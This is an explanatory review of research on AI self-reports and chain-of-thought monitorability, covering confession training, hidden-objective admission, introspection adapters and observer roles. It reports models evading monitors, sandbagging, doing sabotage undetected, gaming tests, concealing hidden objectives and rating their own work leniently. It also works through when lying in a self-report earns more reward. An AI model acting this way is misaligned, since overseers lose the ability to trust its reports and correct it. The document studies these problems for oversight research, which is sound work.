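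Later studies found that penalising only a model's final output, without grading its reasoning, can still make the reasoning less revealing, and that this can carry over to tasks outside the training. A model uses the same parameters to write both, so training that discourages certain statements in one can discourage them in the other. Kaufmann and colleagues found the worst effects where the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the outcome, as when cheating raises the outcome reward but mentioning it lowers the reasoning reward.

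Companies have nonetheless graded reasoning by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had done this while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it reads. OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expected that enough pressure would damage monitorability, and it kept its aim of not grading reasoning. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos. The error also affected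 two earlier models before anyone noticed.

OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to do meaningful harm to monitorability. In March 2026, it published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. The news site Forkast gives Astra's score for such control as 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol.

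When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests like these, and that it found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning. But *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes a passage from the system card showing that incriminating information also fell in standard tests, where nobody encouraged evasion.

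OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of that drop could be because Astra no longer writes down things the monitor would have flagged. In a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI adds that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that such a result should be read alongside the limits of its monitoring.

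OpenAI's results establish that Astra's reasoning became less informative, but none of this evidence shows that penalties caused the decline. Astra also uses a looped architecture, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation without written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that experts alarmed by this design mainly feared other companies would take it further, and did not claim it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. A more capable model may also need to write down less on easier tasks.

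### From monitors to a model's own answers

Most of the monitors in these experiments were probes or other language models. No experimenter asked the model whether it had cheated and then penalised it for saying yes. Applying the results to self-monitoring is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some results than for others.

The results for judges should apply most directly to self-reports. A model that reviews its own response by rereading it does much the same job as the judge Qwen3 235B, and the responses that fooled that judge also fooled three others. The model would probably miss many of them too if it had no privileged access to its own behaviour. Such access might let it catch cheating that an outside reader can't see, which could make its answers more reliable.

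However, a model's own answers are more vulnerable to training than a separate judge's verdicts, because the judge's parameters stayed fixed while the model changed. If a developer uses the model being trained as its own monitor, each update can change both the behaviour and the verdict on it, even when the developer scores only the behaviour. A self-report is closer to a probe, whose readings depend on activations that training can alter. But the probe's own parameters were fixed, while training can also change how a model turns its activations into an answer. Rewarding the report separately from the behaviour might counter these effects on the report.

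Wong and colleagues' coding task could test the inference. Researchers could replace the judge by asking the model whether it had solved the problem properly, then use the original tests to check its answer. In one set of runs they would ask the model being trained, and in another they would ask a copy frozen at the start. If both missed more cheating over time, the model would have learned responses that are hard to recognise as cheating. If only the model being trained missed more, training would have changed how it answers the question.

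## Training a model to report on itself accurately

The penalties in the last section applied to misbehaviour that a monitor caught, so a model could get more reward by hiding it. Training can also favour accurate self-reports. A developer can reward the report for accuracy and ensure that admitting to an act never lowers the reward for that act. Lying then does nothing to protect that reward, and the same optimization that found ways around a monitor may produce truthful reports.

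A model often has the information it needs to report on itself accurately. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on programming tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. The agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the episodes, and called their own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%. Models varied widely in how much of this they told the user, but the agents that didn't tell the user mostly knew enough to do so.

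### How confession training works

OpenAI calls its version of this idea confession training. After answering a request, the model gets a further message requesting a confession, a report on whether the answer did what it should have. In the format described by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, the model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and then lists any uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

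Barak and colleagues compare confession training to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a human offender, the model is rewarded for confessing and also keeps the reward it earned by misbehaving, so cheating is as rewarding as it was before. Confessions reveal misconduct after it happens, and developers need other methods to prevent it.

The judge doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, so OpenAI can ask for confessions throughout its ordinary training. If OpenAI asked for them only in safety tests, a model might learn to be candid only when a situation looks like a test.

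### When honesty pays

Suppose a model has cheated. Let h be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession, and f the probability that it accepts a false claim of good behaviour. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, honesty earns h on average and lying earns f. Honesty therefore pays when

h > f

The judge can be quite bad and still meet this condition. In an example from Barak and colleagues, a model facing a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it gets more reward by cheating. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time. But confessing honestly is still the better strategy if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. That should be easy, because a model that has hacked a test can show how it did it.

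The condition is harder to meet if confessing also lowers the model's reward for its answer. If it lowers that reward by L points, honesty earns more than lying only when h > f + L. When f is 0.5, any L above 0.5 makes lying the better strategy, even with a judge that accepts every honest confession. The reward for confessing therefore has to be separate from the reward for the answer.

The value of f isn't fixed either. Training tries out many confessions and reinforces the ones that score well, so h has to exceed the acceptance rate of the best lie the model finds, and it has to do so for each kind of misconduct. If the judge can check most kinds but can't check one of them, training will reward honesty about most things and lying about that one. Average accuracy could stay high while the model's reports on that kind of misconduct became unreliable.

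So far the model has known that it cheated. Now suppose it only thinks there is a probability q that it broke a rule. Let g be the chance that the judge accepts a true claim of compliance, and a the chance that it accepts a mistaken admission. Admitting the fault pays when

q(h − f) > (1 − q)(g − a)

With h and g at 0.9, f at 0.5 and a at 0.2, this requires q to be above 64%. A model that thought there was a 60% chance it had broken the rule would get a higher reward by claiming that it hadn't. The reward can therefore favour a misleading report even from a model that has nothing to hide, unless the judge also rewards saying "I'm not sure".

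### A judge that the model could fool

OpenAI tested the idea with a judge it knew was weak. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, for example alternating between 12 and 18. The judge was poor at counting, and the model learned to pass a sentence of the wrong length by writing "(12)" after it. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule.

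The same weak judge also scored the confessions, which became more accurate throughout training until they were right nearly 100% of the time when the answer had broken the rule. In one case, the model wrote a letter in the voice of a chef and labelled its sentences 12 and 18. In its confession, it marked the word-count objective as failed and said that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. Barak and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a fault in a long answer is hard to find but easy to check once the model has pointed it out.

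This is the best evidence that optimization can improve a self-report. The model had already learned to fool the judge about its answers during training, and it could have given false confessions too. But miscounted words are among the easiest kinds of misconduct to verify, so h was probably close to 1. Without a comparison run that rewarded only the answers, it is also hard to tell how much the confession reward contributed. The model may have confessed more accurately partly because it learned to count more carefully when asked.

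OpenAI also compared a model's confessions before and after training on a broader set of behaviours, using several tests unlike the training tasks, each built around one kind of bad behaviour. When the behaviour hadn't occurred, training made little difference, because the model already tended to deny it or not mention it. When it had occurred, the trained model was significantly more likely to state that an objective had failed because of it, whereas the untrained model had often said it wasn't sure. Training therefore made the model better at telling the two cases apart, not just readier to confess. As before, the cause could be greater honesty or more thorough checking. Either would benefit an overseer, but only greater honesty would help with a model that would otherwise hide something.

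### Where confessions fail

Models confess less reliably when they broke an instruction out of confusion than when they did it on purpose. This follows from the condition above, since a confused model has a low q and no evidence to offer. It is somewhat reassuring that many of the confession errors involve mistakes and few involve deliberate violations. But an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake still does harm, and it will probably report in its confession that it did the task correctly.

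On one test, confessions seemed to get worse with training. The test warned the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to sandbag. OpenAI's researchers read the failures and found that most were borderline. The model had admitted to submitting wrong answers but hadn't explicitly said it did so to stay under the limit. That motive matters most here, because wrong answers alone could be honest mistakes. Motives are also harder to verify than word counts, so a judge may have less basis for rewarding a model that admits to one.

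A confession covers only the questions on its form. Barak and colleagues expect that a model might answer every question honestly but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, even one that its chain of thought might have revealed. In their tests, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though the confession helped on some tests. Many of the tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not really misconduct, so a confession would not cover it. Confessions do have the advantage of working for models that write no chain of thought.

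### Confessing against instructions

In OpenAI's tests, the model had few reasons to lie in its confession. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) added such a reason in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 385 school-level questions, making 770 short conversations in which the user then asks whether the answer was true and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on the full conversations, so it learned both to make some factual mistakes and to admit them.

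The test was very different from the training. The developer's instructions gave the model a hidden objective, such as secretly sharing a user's location with an outside address while planning a day trip, and told it to keep the objective confidential. After 20 to 150 turns, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. The untrained model always denied it, while the trained model admitted it with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of admissions that were true, and a perfect score is 1. False admissions occurred in at most 1% of cases.

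Recovering the details of each objective was harder. The researchers split each objective into three parts and recovered 28% to 100% of the parts, depending on the task, compared with none from the untrained model. They then gave the model an innocent-sounding decoy objective to offer if it came under suspicion, but this made no difference on three of the four tasks. Questions about harm worked least well, perhaps because some objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not clearly harmful.

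These admissions required little self-knowledge, because the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions. The training made the model more willing to repeat it, but the model still completed its hidden objectives and avoided the attention of a separate monitor about as often as before.

An objective that a model has absorbed through training is harder for it to report, because no text states it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) created hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known implanted habit, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of removable extra weights, to make every version describe its own habit. They hoped the adapter would also work for habits that were not in its training data.

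One test of the adapter used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning habits and were further trained not to confess them. An automated investigator with ten guesses per model identified the habit in 59% of cases when it had access to the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Another model had learned to exploit biases in its reward system and to hide this. With the adapter, it disclosed 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the underlying aim of scoring well with the reward system.

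The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. It often describes habits it was trained on even when the model doesn't have them. For two models that secretly underperformed, or sandbagged, 33.0% of its reports mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for misaligned models that weren't sandbagging. An auditor could use a difference like that as a lead, but not as proof.

### A separate observer in the same model

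In confession training, the assistant reports on itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) instead assigns the reporting to a separate role, the observer, which runs on the same weights and receives the same conversation but describes the assistant in the third person. The researchers built the observer into Qwen3.6 27B, an open model.

In the first stage of training, the observer learned from two kinds of question. Some asked it to predict the assistant's next reply, with answers based on five sampled replies. Others asked about a reply that the assistant had already written under a secret instruction, such as to adopt a certain persona, which the observer could not see. In the second stage, it reasoned before answering harder questions, including how often the assistant would show some behaviour if the prompt were changed. If it answered p and the measured frequency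 was y, its reward was

1 − (p − y)²

A model maximises this reward by stating the frequency it expects. That avoids the problem in the earlier calculation, where an unsure model did best by claiming compliance.

The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that had not been part of its training. The assistant had changed its moral judgement to please the user, given a false answer when the user mentioned a harmful plan, tried to game a coding test, lied about running code or being human, or let irrelevant values sway a numerical estimate. The average AUROC was as follows:

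| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, with the assistant reporting on itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| External model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Separate model reading the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer got the top score only when the researchers read off the probabilities it gave to each possible answer, without letting it reason first. When it reasoned and then stated a probability in words, its AUROC was 0.823, against 0.822 for the external model, GLM-5.3. The researchers think the stated numbers are coarser, which would reduce accuracy somewhat. For now, an overseer who sees only the observer's words would do about as well with a capable external model, although GLM-5.3 is much larger than the observer.

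The observer's lead over honesty training is also narrow. A prompt asking for complete candour raised the honesty-trained model's average to 0.884. The remaining gap comes from the test on numerical estimates, where the observer scored 0.890 and the honesty-trained model 0.767. On the other four tests, their averages were almost identical.

The study also covers only one model, and the assistant answered without reasoning in nearly all the test transcripts. One of the five tests has only 40 items. None of the tests used a model with a hidden objective learned in training, the case Shenoy and colleagues tried to address. The researchers leave open whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or has just learned a good theory of how the assistant behaves.

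### How much the shared weights help

An observer that shares the assistant's weights can use the activations behind a reply, including information the assistant never wrote down. To test whether this helps, the researchers trained two larger outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data about Qwen. Their average AUROCs were 0.684 and 0.647, far below the observer's 0.907, though an appendix gives 0.663 for the best of three Inkling runs. The researchers conclude that privileged access improves oversight.

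The true benefit is probably smaller than this gap, because both trained outsiders, Inkling and Nemotron, did much worse than GLM-5.3, an outsider with no such training. When the assistant claimed to be human or to have run code that it hadn't, most of the evidence was in the text. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on these cases, and no Inkling or Nemotron run scored above 0.63. The training or the format of the questions probably made them poor monitors, since a lack of access to Qwen's activations can't explain such low scores. A fair comparison would need a trained outsider that does at least as well as an untrained one.

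The pattern across tests offers weaker support for privileged access. The observer's lead was largest on flattery and numerical estimates, where the assistant's reply often doesn't show what influenced it. The lead was small or absent where the text revealed the misbehaviour. We would expect this pattern if the observer had some inside information, but its practice at predicting Qwen's behaviour could also have produced it.

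### What the shared weights cost

One drawback is that models rate their own work leniently, as Khullar and colleagues found. Asking for the rating in a later message, after the model had finished its patch, raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.92, well below the 0.99 in a fresh conversation. More reasoning did not consistently help. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when asked about the leak as its own act. Swings in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

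Khullar and colleagues point out that a developer can largely avoid a model's leniency toward its own work by moving the work into a new conversation. But the model then reads the work as an outsider would, and may lose access to the activations that produced it. A developer who wants that inside information has to accept some risk of leniency.

The observer role may combine the advantages of staying in the same conversation and speaking as someone else. It scored higher than an assistant trained to report in the first person, 0.907 against 0.877. But the training runs differed in several other ways, and nobody measured whether the observer was less lenient.

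The other drawback is that training the report also changes the behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues' recognition training, for example, made most of their models easier to compromise, and it did not carry over to a differently worded question. To prevent such effects, the observer study repeatedly trained the assistant to match its original outputs. The assistant largely kept its abilities, but it still drifted, and its answers became shorter. In a rechecked sample of the observer's training data, only 70% of the lessons about future replies and 34% of those about finished replies still fitted the new assistant, so the observer had partly learned to describe the old one. Even so, the observer's AUROC on the new assistant was 0.899.

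Some of the changes were useful. After the training, asking the assistant about its behaviour worked almost as well as asking the observer, and the assistant's AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The external model improved only slightly, to 0.848, so most of the assistant's gain probably didn't come from more transparent replies. The assistant may have learned some of the observer's skill.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts its honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off during ordinary tasks, so training the reporter cannot change the assistant. Further training of the assistant, however, could still alter the activations that the reporter depends on.

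*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports as a training signal for the assistant, since this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. In *hacktrace* (2026), a training penalty based on self-reports increasingly fell on honest, successful answers as well. A developer can still use such reports to stop an action or start an investigation.

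### Choosing a model by its self-audit

Self-reports that are useful within one model can mislead a developer who compares models. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about an invented user and asked for things like a dating profile or a description of the user's home. Each model then checked its own text for claims about the user that the facts didn't support. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the twelve, judged the same texts. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human 95% of the time about which were unsupported.

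The outside judge counted between 35% and 49% of each model's claims as unsupported. The models' own counts ranged from 13% to 58%, and models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have more of them by the judge's count. Qwen3 8B reported the lowest share, 13.0%, but had the highest according to the judge, 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 reported the highest share, 58.2%, compared with the judge's 43.1%.

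The rank correlation between the two counts was −0.60. Sun and colleagues call this exploratory, because it covers only twelve models and the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The result also depends heavily on Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models that reported the fewest problems. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only −0.33. It is safer to conclude only that self-audits showed no sign of ranking the models correctly.

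The likely reason is that models differ in how strict they are, which signal detection theory calls their criterion, so the raw count reflects the criterion as well as the text. The criterion matters less within a single model, where self-audits were fairly good at identifying responses with more unsupported claims than usual. The AUROC was above 0.75 for nine of the twelve models, but only 0.58 for Qwen3 8B.

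This is a small, real example of selection on a self-report. A developer who picked the model with the cleanest self-audit would have picked the one that fabricated the most, even with no attacker and no training against the audit.

### Which results faced adaptive pressure

Most of these reports never faced anything that could adjust to them:

| Result | What pushed against an accurate report | Could it adapt to the report? |
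|---|---|---|
| Confessions with a weak judge | Training that would reward any lie the judge accepted | Yes, on word counts |
| Admitting a hidden objective | Instructions to conceal it, and a decoy | No |
| Introspection adapters | Earlier training not to confess | No, it ended before the adapter was applied |
| Observer role | Fixed prompts that tempted the assistant to misbehave | No |
| Models rating their own work | Only the fact that the work was theirs | No |
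| Self-audits of invented facts | Nothing deliberate | No |

Even the weak-judge experiment tested only part of the problem. The model could discover false confessions that the judge would accept, but OpenAI had designed the rewards so that the model gained nothing by hiding its misconduct. None of these studies tested an attacker who needs the model to stay silent or a training process that rewards silence, and either would put much more pressure on the model to hide misconduct.

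Separate rewards may not keep that pressure out permanently. Suppose a developer uses confessions to decide which training tasks to repair and which models to release. Models would still be rewarded for honest confessions, but the developer would fix the causes of the cheating they confess to, so the remaining cheating would increasingly be the kind they don't confess to.
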